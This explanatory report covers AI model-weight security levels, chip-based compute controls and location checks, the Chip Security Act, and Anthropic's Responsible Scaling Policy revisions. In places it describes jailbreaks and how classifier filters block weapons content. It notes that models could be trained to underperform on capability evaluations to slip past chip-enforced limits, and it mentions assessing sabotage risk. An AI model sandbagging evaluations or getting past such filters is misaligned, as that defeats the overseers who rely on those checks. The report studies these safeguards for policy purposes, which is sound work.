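Companies do not publish their security levels, so the available figures are estimates by people familiar with the companies. In February 2024, Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic, offered an "informed guess" that most leading AI companies were between SL2 and SL3. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most were just finishing SL2 and approaching SL3, that a few might be starting on SL4, and that some were much lower. The estimates roughly agree, but both come from advocates of stronger security, and neither includes measurements. Both also predate the security changes that followed break-ins by AI agents in 2026.

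*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the list of attackers that Anthropic's "ASL-3" security standard was meant to cover. It includes criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that attack widely without choosing a target. The list leaves out states that devise a new attack for one particular company, which are the attackers that matter at SL5.

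Other companies had promised less. According to Nevo, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 security for models that substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, and OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures even for models that make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a project page from its host, the Institute for Security and Technology, forecasts that on the current path AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

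### Why no company goes first

Isolated networks, signed code and supervised access slow researchers down. Ladish guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget and perhaps five years of research and development, though he said his cost estimate was not well calibrated. If only one company adopted SL5, it would fall behind its rivals. The benefit would also be limited, because a state that failed to steal that company's model could steal a similar one from a competitor.

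Companies might therefore agree to adopt SL5 together, since theft hurts all of them. If a state or a rival can steal a model as soon as it exists, a careful developer has no lead to use for safety work. But even an honest company has no simple way to prove that it has kept such an agreement, since it can't show rivals its defences without revealing them to potential thieves.

As an invented example, suppose joint adoption is worth 3 to each company, adopting while the other secretly cheats is worth −9, and carrying on as before is worth 0. If a company believes its rival will keep the agreement with probability *q*, adopting is worth 3*q* − 9(1 − *q*), or 12*q* − 9. That is positive only when *q* is above 0.75, so both companies may refuse an agreement that would benefit them both because neither trusts the other enough. Independent inspections would help by raising *q*. But if a company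 would gain more than 3 by cheating an honest rival, it has reason to cheat even a rival it fully trusts, so the agreement also needs penalties.

Some companies may well be in that position. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that some developers not far behind the leaders would treat a pause by one of them as an opportunity, so he doubts that the race is a coordination problem at all. He was writing about pauses, but SL5 would slow a company in much the same way. If he is right, publishing a better standard will not lead companies to adopt it unless a law or a customer, such as a government, requires it.

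Parts of the standard could make inspection easier. The chips it describes can prove cryptographically to a distant computer which software they are running. An inspector could use this to check the chips remotely, but would still have to visit the building and examine how the company vets its staff.

### Security work at Anthropic

Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its Responsible Scaling Policy and later led its rewrite. His account is one of the few that describe what happened when a company made securing model weights a formal goal. He writes in a personal capacity and is defending a revision he pushed for, so he has some reason to stress the old policy's faults.

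He believes the policy prompted a concerted company-wide effort to reach the ASL-3 standard. Security capacity grew faster than it otherwise would have, which he counts as a benefit. But the policy cannot explain all of the growth. Anthropic's security team had two part-time members in 2022, according to Ladish, and a few dozen people by February 2024, only five months after the policy appeared.

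Anthropic put much of its effort into a few prominent measures, especially limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Karnofsky thinks those limits were a reasonable bet, but he worries that this focus led Anthropic to underinvest in the "unsexy" side of security, the many small improvements that protect against a wide range of threats. Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it meant protecting the weights even from skilled employees who had permission to use them, which he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not cover such employees, and he believes Anthropic would probably have met that easier standard without the limits on outgoing data.

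This resembles the school in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, where a bonus for test scores draws hours away from everything else. The published target covered the weights, so work on protecting them became visible and earned credit inside the company, while patching small security holes did not. This case doesn't fit the common claim that measures built for a sudden capability jump are neglected, because protecting the weights is such a measure and it got the attention. Public commitments seem able to make this kind of work attractive, at least for a while and at the expense of other security work.

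The next target did not have the same effect. Most people took the old policy to mean that Anthropic would have to protect its weights against state-backed attackers once its models passed certain thresholds. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of that happening within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar. The urgency disappeared, and the choice seemed to be between long shots and small improvements. (Anthropic has since dropped the requirement.)

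He also questions whether protecting weights is the best security goal. He still considers it extremely important, but he now better understands how hard it is against the strongest attackers, and suggests that the same energy might be better used on broader but less impressive security. In terms of the earlier comparison, he thinks another dollar may do more good on ordinary fixes than on the weights, whether or not a jump comes.

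That is a strong argument about what a company's existing security staff should do next. RAND similarly recommends that companies generally complete one level before investing in the next, except that a company that has to climb several levels in a few years should start early on the slowest items. Ordinary fixes may also lose some of their value in a jump, if the new model can find flaws that human experts missed. A physical limit on outgoing data is harder to get around by cleverness alone. The two kinds of work also need partly different people, since a team that patches servers cannot design a chip, so an outside funder could pay for early chip and building designs without taking anyone away from the patching.

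### Who pays

No public total exists for spending on SL5, and the traceable grants are small. RAND paid for its study with gifts from its supporters. The SL5 Task Force began as a project of the Institute for Security and Technology, which says in its *annual report 2025* that it "incubated" the group. Neither the institute's page on the project nor the draft standard names a funder or gives a budget.

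Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Institute for Security and Technology* records $400,000 from the philanthropic Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024. The task force did not exist until 2025, so the grant may have paid for something else. The Foresight Institute, another non-profit, lists the task force under "AI for Security" for 2026 in *Lisa Thiergart*, but gives no amount. Foresight's programme for security projects does not seem to be expanding. Its *Request for Proposals* covers tools for securing advanced AI, but announces a change of focus and only a few awards in the coming round.

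These records probably understate the effort. Companies and agencies lend skilled staff, whose time doesn't appear in a grant database. MATS, a research training programme where Thiergart is a mentor, also describes the group as a "tech lab" that is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading AI companies. That work needs funding, which may come from the companies. So the small grants do not prove that SL5 work as a whole is short of money.

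Ordinary security, by contrast, has support from both industry and government. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM, Cisco and other large firms formed an alliance to develop shared tools for finding and fixing software flaws (Tarre, 2026, *Nvidia backs open AI security alliance with tech giants*). The US government has put $20 million into two AI centres, one for manufacturing and one for defending critical infrastructure against cyberattacks (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST, MITRE Partner on $20m AI Centers For Manufacturing and Cybersecurity*). The share of companies using AI to manage their cybersecurity also rose from 17% in May 2023 to 55% in August 2024, according to figures cited by Nevo.

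So security as a whole is not neglected. Firms pay for it because breaches cost them money and customers ask about it. Some of this spending also helps with SL5, since each level includes the defences of the levels below it. But better tools for patching software do not produce a shielded building or a chip whose data its host computer cannot read, and a funder who sees "AI security" in a budget could easily think that somebody has already covered both.

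### Cost, delay and credit

No company operates at SL5 because doing so would be expensive and would slow the company down. Spending a third of its budget on security would be a heavy burden, but the larger worry is that rivals would carry on at full pace. The common explanation mentions only the expense. If every company had to meet the same standard, each would spend just as much but be at much less of a disadvantage.

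Writing standards, testing prototypes and talking to chip designers cost very little next to a data centre and don't require a company to slow down, so neither expense nor loss of speed is a good explanation for any shortage of preparation. The long wait for results is a more relevant explanation. A chip feature requested in 2026 might protect a model in 2028 or later, and the people who asked for it may have moved on by then. The task force's decision to begin with the slowest items suggests that its members see the same problem, and that a team with no other duties will work on it.

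The evidence that a lack of credit explains the neglect is mixed. Ladish says that victims never detect most attacks by states, so a company may not learn that its defences failed, let alone that they worked. That should make good protection hard to recognise and reward. But a public target at Anthropic gave weight protection more prominence than routine security, and RAND and the task force found dozens of specialists willing to help. A lack of credit could still put off a donor who wants to point to results, but there is no evidence in this case that it did.

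Of the rival explanations, the role of governments has the most support here. A philanthropist can pay for a design, a prototype or a year of engineers' time, and some of these may be very good value while the chip designs for 2028 can still change. But only a government can grant security clearances, share secret intelligence about planned thefts, or order its own spies to test the defences.

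## Controls built into AI chips

Good security only keeps thieves from running a stolen model, while a rule built into AI chips could also limit the company that trained it. Training a leading model takes at least tens of thousands of chips, and only a few companies design them, so a change to their products would eventually reach almost every large developer.

Two proposals for controls built into AI chips have very different supporters. The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a design for chips that could enforce an international agreement on AI. Its backers are mostly safety researchers and a few philanthropists. Location checks show roughly where a chip is. Leading members of both parties in the US Congress support them because they want to stop smugglers from taking American chips to China.

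### How a flexHEG would enforce an agreement

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes two additions to an AI chip. One is a guarantee processor, a small general-purpose computer that all data and instructions must pass through to enter or leave the AI chip. The other is a tamper-resistant enclosure around the chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. The original concept came from David Dalrymple, a researcher at the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

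Suppose, with invented numbers, that seven states agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model without their permission. The chips could enforce that limit as follows:

1. Engineers write the limit into the guarantee processor's software. The processor accepts the new version only if enough of the states, say five of the seven, have signed it with their cryptographic keys.
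2. A developer starts training on 100,000 chips, each of which performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. Every guarantee processor counts the operations on its own chip, signs the count and exchanges it with the others.
3. After about 11.6 days, the total reaches 10²⁶. Unless the developer has a licence from the states, the guarantee processors block further training.
4. If the developer cuts into an enclosure to get around the block, sensors set off a circuit that erases the secret keys inside. The circuit can also blow microscopic fuses in the AI chip, which destroys it.
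5. Every three months or so, the guarantee processor needs a newly signed update, or it stops the chip from working. The states can use these updates to repair security flaws or change the limit.

The processors could certify that a training run stayed below the limit without revealing the exact total, so the developer would not have to show anyone its model. States could also use the hardware only to check claims, with no automatic enforcement. Another rule could let model weights leave a chip only in encrypted form that only other approved chips could read, which would make stolen copies useless.

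### A limit that applies to any model

The number of operations does not depend on what the model can do. In the earlier example of models N and N+1, a limit on computation would halt N+1's training at the same point whether N+1 was weak or strong, and N+1 could not avoid the limit by doing badly on tests.

If a new training method needed less computation, the states could lower the limit in the next update, but first they would have to notice the problem and agree on a new number. A capability jump might not leave them enough time. Petrie and colleagues consider the ability to revise the limit one of the design's main attractions, but it is less robust to a jump than the limit already in the chips.

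Some of the other rules they suggest depend much more on the model. For example, chips could require regular capability evaluations during training and stop the training once a model scores too high. Petrie and colleagues warn that a developer might train the model to underperform on these evaluations, a problem they say nobody has solved. Chips also can't detect a user's intentions, because a model that looks for flaws in software performs much the same computation whether its user wants to repair the flaws or exploit them.

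The states themselves might leave the agreement. One that makes its own chips could do so gradually by producing ordinary chips again. Petrie and colleagues present a simple model in which the agreement is stable if a cheating state has at most a 75% chance of winning the race for dominance, an uncoordinated race carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning is less than about 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power. If a state counts both losing and catastrophe as worth nothing, cheating is then worth at most 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5, or about 1.01 times the value of keeping the agreement. That is close to break-even, so a state somewhat more confident of winning might cheat.

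### Years of work, and how secure the result would be

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that the research and development would take several years. They were confident that some version was feasible but unsure how secure it could be, or how much it would reduce the computing power a buyer gets per dollar. Their report accompanied work on a demonstration model made from off-the-shelf parts for under $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. The builders did not intend the model to meet all the security requirements.

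The guarantee processor has to be fast enough to check the chip's work as it happens. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the processor needs a reliable clock for rules that involve time, a secure source of random numbers, and its own protection against an attacker who gets through the enclosure. The enclosure must also let heat out and allow technicians to maintain the machine.

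A determined state will eventually get through any enclosure, but it may be enough to make breaking in expensive. Suppose each attempt costs $20,000 and destroys the chip half the time. A state that wanted 50,000 unrestricted chips would need about 100,000 attempts, which would cost $2 billion and destroy another 50,000 chips. This applies only to physical attacks that have to be repeated on every chip. An attacker who found a flaw in the guarantee processor's software might be able to unlock all the chips at once, and a very capable model could be good at finding such a flaw.

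Developers might not have to wait for the finished design. Petrie and colleagues suggest that early versions could use a custom network card as the guarantee processor for a server or a small group of servers, with locks, seals and cameras in place of a proper enclosure. That would be quicker but easier to defeat. They also accept that sceptics may be right that flexHEGs would arrive too late. A measure that works against any model still has to be installed before the jump to be of any help.

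### What a fast reply proves

Location checks are much simpler. An advanced AI chip contains a secret key that identifies it. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its key, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. The chip can be at most *ct*/2 from the server, where *c* is the speed of light and *t* is the round-trip time. Light covers 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away. If the server is in Singapore, that chip cannot be in mainland China, which is more than 1,500 km away.

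The real distance is usually much shorter, because signals travel more slowly through optical fibre and rarely take a straight route, and the chip needs time to sign the reply. A slow reply proves very little, since it could come from a distant chip or from a nearby one with a bad connection. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes combining measurements from several servers to narrow down the chip's position. Precision matters most near the border of a country under export controls. A single server can prove that a chip is within 100 km only if the reply arrives in less than 0.7 milliseconds, so the server must be close to the data centre.

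Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, consider location checks possible in about a year. They cite estimates of under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates two to four years, although adding location checks to a working flexHEG would probably take less than one. A strong flexHEG would make location checks unnecessary, because governments could trust the chip to obey its rules wherever it was.

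Smugglers have several ways around the checks. Avellar and Grunewald describe owners who slow the replies to hide a chip's position, or use fast private cables to make it seem closer to a server than it is. The second trick works if the server assumes ordinary internet speeds, but not if it uses the speed of light to calculate how far away the chip could be. A thief who extracted the chip's key could use another machine to answer in its place, and someone who controlled the server could falsify the times.

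The checks also don't work while a chip is in a warehouse or on a ship, which is when smugglers often divert it. A central register would help, because officials could ask about any chip that never appeared at its declared address. Avellar and Grunewald suggest another option, which needs no change to the chip. Officials would pick chips at random and tell their owners to send them to a nearby US embassy within 24 to 48 hours.

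Location checks do not depend on how capable a model is, so they should also still work after a jump. But they do much less than a flexHEG. If N+1 appears in an authorised data centre in Texas, a check will only confirm that its chips are in Texas. Location checks would improve safety mainly by making it harder for others to build a rival model with smuggled chips, or by helping governments monitor a later agreement, a use that Avellar and Grunewald also propose.

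### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop chip smuggling, and members of both parties sponsored a House version. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites a Financial Times investigation that found Nvidia chips worth $1 billion had secretly reached China in three months. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan also called for the government to explore location checks.

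The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill in March 2026, shortly after prosecutors charged three men connected to the server company Super Micro with smuggling. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the alleged scheme fooled inspectors with non-working copies of servers that carried the original manufacturer's labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. A cryptographic check is harder to fool this way because a non-working copy does not contain the right key.

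Accounts differ on what the committee passed. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, drawing on a congressional press release, reports that the bill makes location verification mandatory. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the committee voted 42 to 0 for a lighter version. That version did not require companies to install tracking technology or a remote off switch. It accepted some existing business practices as security mechanisms and let the commerce secretary waive certain rules that would hurt American competitiveness.

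The Chip Security Act gained momentum in November 2026. The Senate had already put it into its version of the annual defence bill, together with two other bills on chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The White House had given technical advice on some of the measures but had not endorsed them.

On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed agreed to include all three bills in the final defence package, according to Eastland's sources in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), the head of an advocacy group that supports the measures was more cautious, putting the chance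 that at least a couple of them would pass at up to 65%.

According to Eastland, the final version of the Act directs the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or "inventory monitoring" for advanced chips sent abroad. Companies may therefore be able to comply without building delay-based checks into their chips. How much the Act would promote hardware-enabled mechanisms will depend on the rules the department writes.

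### Nvidia's tracking software

Nvidia started building location software before any law required it. In 2025 it announced an optional monitoring service, now called Fleet Intelligence, that measures things like power use and errors and can also show where chips are. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* pointed out that smugglers would not choose to install it.

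On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang testified to the Senate, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the service is free and already covers more than 100,000 chips. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the software uses server data and signal delay to assess whether chips are where they should be.

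Once the software is compulsory, investigators will have a reason to ask questions when a chip fails to report. But the rule covers cloud companies, while much smuggling goes through distributors and shell companies that disappear after a sale. According to Nvidia's technical description, the cryptographic identity check works on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the widely smuggled H100. Nvidia also plans physical inspections, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that the company has disclosed no penalties for customers who don't comply.

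### Who paid for prototypes

The best-documented money for flexHEGs came from a single grant round. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) lists recommended grants of about $4.1 million:

| Recipient | Amount | Main funder |
|---|---:|---|
| Amodo Design | $1,229,000 | Jaan Tallinn |
| Earendil, for security layers | $778,000 | Jaan Tallinn |
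| Earendil, for standards infrastructure | $564,000 | Jaan Tallinn |
| University of Southern California | $512,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| TamperSec | $461,000 | Jaan Tallinn |
| Oregon State University | $271,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute and University of Massachusetts Amherst | $233,000 | Future of Life Institute |
| Mila | $29,000 | Future of Life Institute |
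| Center for AI Safety | $22,000 | Future of Life Institute |

Tallinn, a technology investor, was to give $2.7 million, all to companies. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, was to give $1 million to universities and research organisations. A third donor, Blake Borgeson, was to add $0.4 million across all nine grants. These amounts were recommendations, and the fund warned that practical difficulties might prevent some payments.

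The total was slightly more than the $1 million to $4 million the fund had expected to distribute, so the fund does not seem to have lacked good proposals. Its call for applications asked for working prototypes within 12 months and offered to pay more for faster results. Grantees could show success with a video of a demonstration, which is about as easy to assess as a research result can be.

Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, planned to award between $2 million and $10 million in 2025 through its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*. The request covered location checks, tamper-resistant enclosures and a research organisation to build flexHEGs. The call has closed, but these figures are what Longview expected to spend, so they can't be added to the $4.1 million as money paid. Longview preferred designs that could work on existing chips within one to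 five years, which favours location checks over a full flexHEG.

Governments have funded some of the research. ARIA commissioned the 2025 report by Petrie and colleagues, and two ARIA staff members had helped write the 2024 report. Longview invited proposals to plan a larger effort on tamper resistance, perhaps at the Pentagon's research agency, which suggests that it knew of no such programme at the time. For the 2027 fiscal year, the Trump administration requested $450 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls, but that money would fund the whole bureau, not only chip checks.

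These amounts are small by the chip industry's standards. During Huang's Senate hearing, Senator Jim Banks accused Nvidia of spending $5 million to lobby against one of his earlier export bills. If he is right, Nvidia spent more opposing that bill than the three donors committed to flexHEGs in the 2024 round.

### Back doors, surveillance and lost sales

Nvidia's main public objection, made in August 2025, is that its chips should contain no "kill switches" or back doors because hackers could use them too (Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025)). This objection is weak against a location check, which only needs the chip to answer a message, but much stronger against flexHEGs, because a chip that stops working without a signed update does have a kill switch.

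Petrie and colleagues reply that the design would be open to public inspection, and that owners could compile the updates themselves from published code. Outsiders could not trigger the tamper response remotely, since its circuits would be separate from the guarantee processor. To prevent governments from imposing ever harsher rules, chips could always return to a permanent basic version that limits only the size of a cluster. These are good protections against a hidden back door or an abusive government, but they do less against Nvidia's other worry, that any added component may contain undiscovered flaws.

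Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system for controlling computing could also be used for surveillance or repression. They would require several rival states to approve each rule, and they want the rules to run on the chip itself, so that no data leaves without the owner's permission. Location checks are less coercive, but they still require giving an outsider some information. Fleet Intelligence sends much more than a chip's location to a dashboard that Nvidia hosts. Longview asked for designs that reveal which country a chip is in but not its exact position.

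Cost is not a serious obstacle to location checks. Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the three months to October 2026, according to Eastland, and the highest cost estimate for a year of landmark servers is about half a percent of that. Lost sales are a bigger concern. Manufacturers earn money from chips that are later smuggled, so they would lose some revenue if the checks worked. An industry group that includes Nvidia earlier called tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia's software has since weakened the claim that it may be infeasible, although nobody has shown how well the software works against a determined smuggler.

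Checks might also help sales, because a chip that can prove its location may be easier to export. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that new export rules were creating extra work for honest buyers and could end up "vilifying an entire region". But he said his company would gladly use Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get approval.

### Why lawmakers chose location checks

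The sponsors of the Chip Security Act want to slow China's AI programme and punish smugglers, and location checks serve those aims immediately. The export-control bureau has too few inspectors to enforce its existing rules, so automated remote checks are attractive. A flexHEG would enforce an international agreement that does not exist. Petrie and colleagues think a comprehensive agreement is very unlikely unless major states come to believe that AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

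Location checks and flexHEGs are both hardware-enabled mechanisms, but location checks can run on some existing chips after a software update, while a full flexHEG needs a new processor and enclosure. Older chips may not be secure enough for location checks, but the remaining work is still much smaller than for a flexHEG. Location checks are therefore cheaper and quicker to develop, and they are also more useful to Congress, so this comparison alone can't show which advantage mattered most in gaining support.

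Offline licensing is a somewhat fairer comparison. It lets a chip work at full speed only while the chip has a valid licence, which a regulator can refuse to renew. Longview hoped to fund a version for current Nvidia chips, though it was still asking whether one was possible. If it is, licensing might be about as quick to introduce as location checks, and it would limit how people use chips instead of only reporting where they are. Yet the House committee chose not to require even a remote off switch. Chipmakers' opposition to such controls probably contributed to that decision, and a shorter development time would not remove their opposition.

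The chance to claim credit may also have helped the bill. An intercepted shipment leads to arrests and a press release, whereas a flexHEG that works leaves nothing to report, because nobody attempts the training run it would have blocked. The timing also fits the expectation that governments act after visible failures. The bill passed its committee days after the Super Micro charges and cleared its last obstacle before the final defence package within weeks of the Nvidia scandal. Neither event was evidence about the chance of a capability jump. Lawmakers were also willing to act while the industry still called the technology unproven, so slow or uncertain results did not deter them.

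Export controls could still help bring about flexHEGs. Petrie and colleagues expect demand for secure, verifiable chips to come first from companies protecting their models and from governments enforcing export rules, with international agreements later. If the Commerce Department requires tamper-resistant location checks, chipmakers will have to develop some of the same parts. If it accepts inventory monitoring instead, they may not, and philanthropists will have to keep paying for the prototypes. Waiting for governments to ask for flexHEGs would be risky if jumps are at all likely, because the engineering takes several years and the request might come only after the jump.

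## Anthropic's promise to pause, and what replaced it

Unlike chip controls, a promise to pause requires no engineering. Anthropic made one in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It never paused under the policy, and it withdrew the promise in February 2026. While the promise was in force, it pushed Anthropic to build some safeguards it might otherwise have neglected, but it did much less to prepare the company for far more capable models.

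### An if-then promise

Anthropic wrote the policy as a set of if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of ability, for example in helping people make biological weapons, the company needed stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. It called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely open. Anthropic (2026) explains that it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

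Anthropic promised to stop training models or delay their release if it became able to build them faster than it could build the required safeguards. As late as May 2025, its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

Anthropic could also revise the policy, and each version allowed exceptions. Williams and Freund trace these in a footnote to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. (Both work at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, but they give their own views.) In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version on, it could do so if another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent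 safeguards. Anthropic would then have to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate the risk.

Version 1.0 also included a margin for error. Anthropic wanted its tests to show that a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach the danger line. If the company tested again after every fourfold increase, it would catch a model before it crossed the line, as long as ability rose smoothly with effective compute. But in October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that its methods could not predict one with confidence.

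The second version therefore asked only for informal estimates. Anthropic considered the risk minimal while capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. So although the promise covered any future model, Anthropic's method of noticing when it had to pause relied on gradual progress.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records eight revisions up to July 2026:

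| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Full tests at least every six months instead of three; no fixed margin; a new threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Two separate thresholds for AI research; no duty to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
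| 3.0 | February 2026 | No promise to pause; new public goals and risk reports |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | A statement that Anthropic remains free to pause; new definitions of some thresholds; more say for an oversight trust in outside reviews |

Anthropic added the research threshold in version 2.0 because AI that reaches it could lead to rapid, unpredictable advances that outpace the company's ability to evaluate risks. This closely resembles a capability jump, so Anthropic had jumps in mind when it revised the policy.

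Some of the changes made the policy easier to follow. In the same month that it began to apply ASL-3, Anthropic dropped the requirement that ASL-3 security protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that stolen model weights mattered less to the weapons threat than a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) that worked for large numbers of users. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the company changed its requirements somewhat when they became inconvenient.

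### Filters for weapons content

The policy's clearest success is a set of filters that block content on chemical and biological weapons. ASL-3 required strong resistance to jailbreaks on these subjects. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says Anthropic would not have reached its current level of resistance without something very much like the policy.

Each filter is a classifier, a separate AI model that sorts text into harmful and harmless. One classifier checks what the user writes. Another checks the answer while the main model, Claude, is still producing it. This second classifier updates its score with each new fragment, so the system can cut the answer off partway. Because the filters are separate from Claude, they can work even when a user has got past the refusals trained into it.

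Anthropic planned several other layers around the filters. Slower, more thorough checks would look for threats after the model had answered. If these checks or an outside tester found a new jailbreak, staff would retrain the filters against it. Anthropic could also adjust the safeguards for vetted users with a good reason, such as safety testers.

All of this checking uses computing power. For the slower checks, Anthropic planned to have a small model scan the conversations and pass anything suspicious to a larger one. Suppose a quick scan uses 1 unit of computing power, a thorough one uses 20, and 2% of conversations look suspicious. The average is then 1 + 0.02 × 20, or 1.4 units per conversation, compared with 20 if the larger model read everything.

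Filters also take up staff time and annoy customers. They sometimes block harmless questions, so staff have to handle complaints and decide who deserves an exemption. Engineers must keep the filters running in the systems that serve customers, and partner companies that offer Claude on their own platforms have to run them too. Karnofsky points out that this work involves many teams with different managers and priorities. The policy helped because everyone knew that the leadership had publicly set this goal, and anyone who endangered it met resistance.

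Written reports added to the pressure. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, it published a report explaining why it believed its safeguards met the standard. Later, when staff wanted to weaken a filter or grant an exemption, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the next update. Publication made routine protective work visible, as it did with the company's security target.

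Anthropic also seems to be getting better at looking for weaknesses. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks. The company compared the system's results with those of its reward programmes, in which hundreds of outsiders tested the biological weapons filters between April and September 2026. The goal was for the system to match or beat the outsiders' combined results, and Anthropic declared it met almost three months early. The company judged its own success, and a better search doesn't show how many weaknesses remain. In version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic says it cannot guarantee the result against attackers who keep adapting.

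Karnofsky is unsure whether the filters deserved so much effort, since strong protection on a few subjects may be worth less than moderate protection on many. The filters are also limited if capability jumps, because they are a gradualist measure. They need regular retraining on newly discovered harmful patterns and, like trained-in refusals, may miss a danger nobody anticipated. So a promise that could in principle have worked in a jump led mainly to a safeguard that needs time to adapt.

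### Why Anthropic withdrew the promise

The policy led to no comparable plan for ASL-4, the level associated with attacks by states. Anthropic had hoped that governments would help by the time models at that level arrived. It could have defined ASL-4 so that compliance was easy, but rejected this because it would have undermined the policy's intended spirit. It also cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible.

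Anthropic had also expected that when a model crossed one of its thresholds, it could clearly show others that AI had become dangerous. Its models then passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing wasn't enough to establish that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish.

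Karnofsky calls this gap the "grey zone". Anthropic activated ASL-3 because it could not rule out the danger, yet more than nine months later it still had no compelling evidence that the danger was high. He expects companies to stay in this position for a long time, and he thinks a company that paused then would appear to be raising a false alarm.

The grey zone exists partly because progress is gradual. After a jump like the one from model N to N+1, the evidence for a pause might be much clearer, but there would be less time to act on it. Test scores alone may still not be enough to decide whether to pause, as with the biology tests.

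Politics also made a pause less attractive. Governments had begun to put competitiveness and economic growth ahead of safety, and Anthropic saw little meaningful progress on safety at the US federal level. Karnofsky says he already knew this by 2026 and wanted to change the policy mainly because of flaws in its design.

One of those flaws was that the promise discouraged honest warnings. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to pause or slow down, which could severely damage the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track. He does not think the company made any unreasonable decisions as a result.

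Attaching a severe consequence to a warning can make the warning less likely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company loses 100 if it declares a model dangerous, because it must then pause, and loses 150 if it stays silent about a model that really is dangerous. On average, it loses less by staying silent unless the chance of danger is above two in three. If a declaration led only to extra safeguards, with a loss of 15, the company would declare the danger at any chance above one in ten.

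On 10 February 2026, shortly before the policy changed, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower threshold for AI research, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that this ability was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a higher one. Anthropic was not necessarily trying to avoid a particular decision. Karnofsky had been pushing for a new policy for about a year, and Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 even though the policy did not require it.

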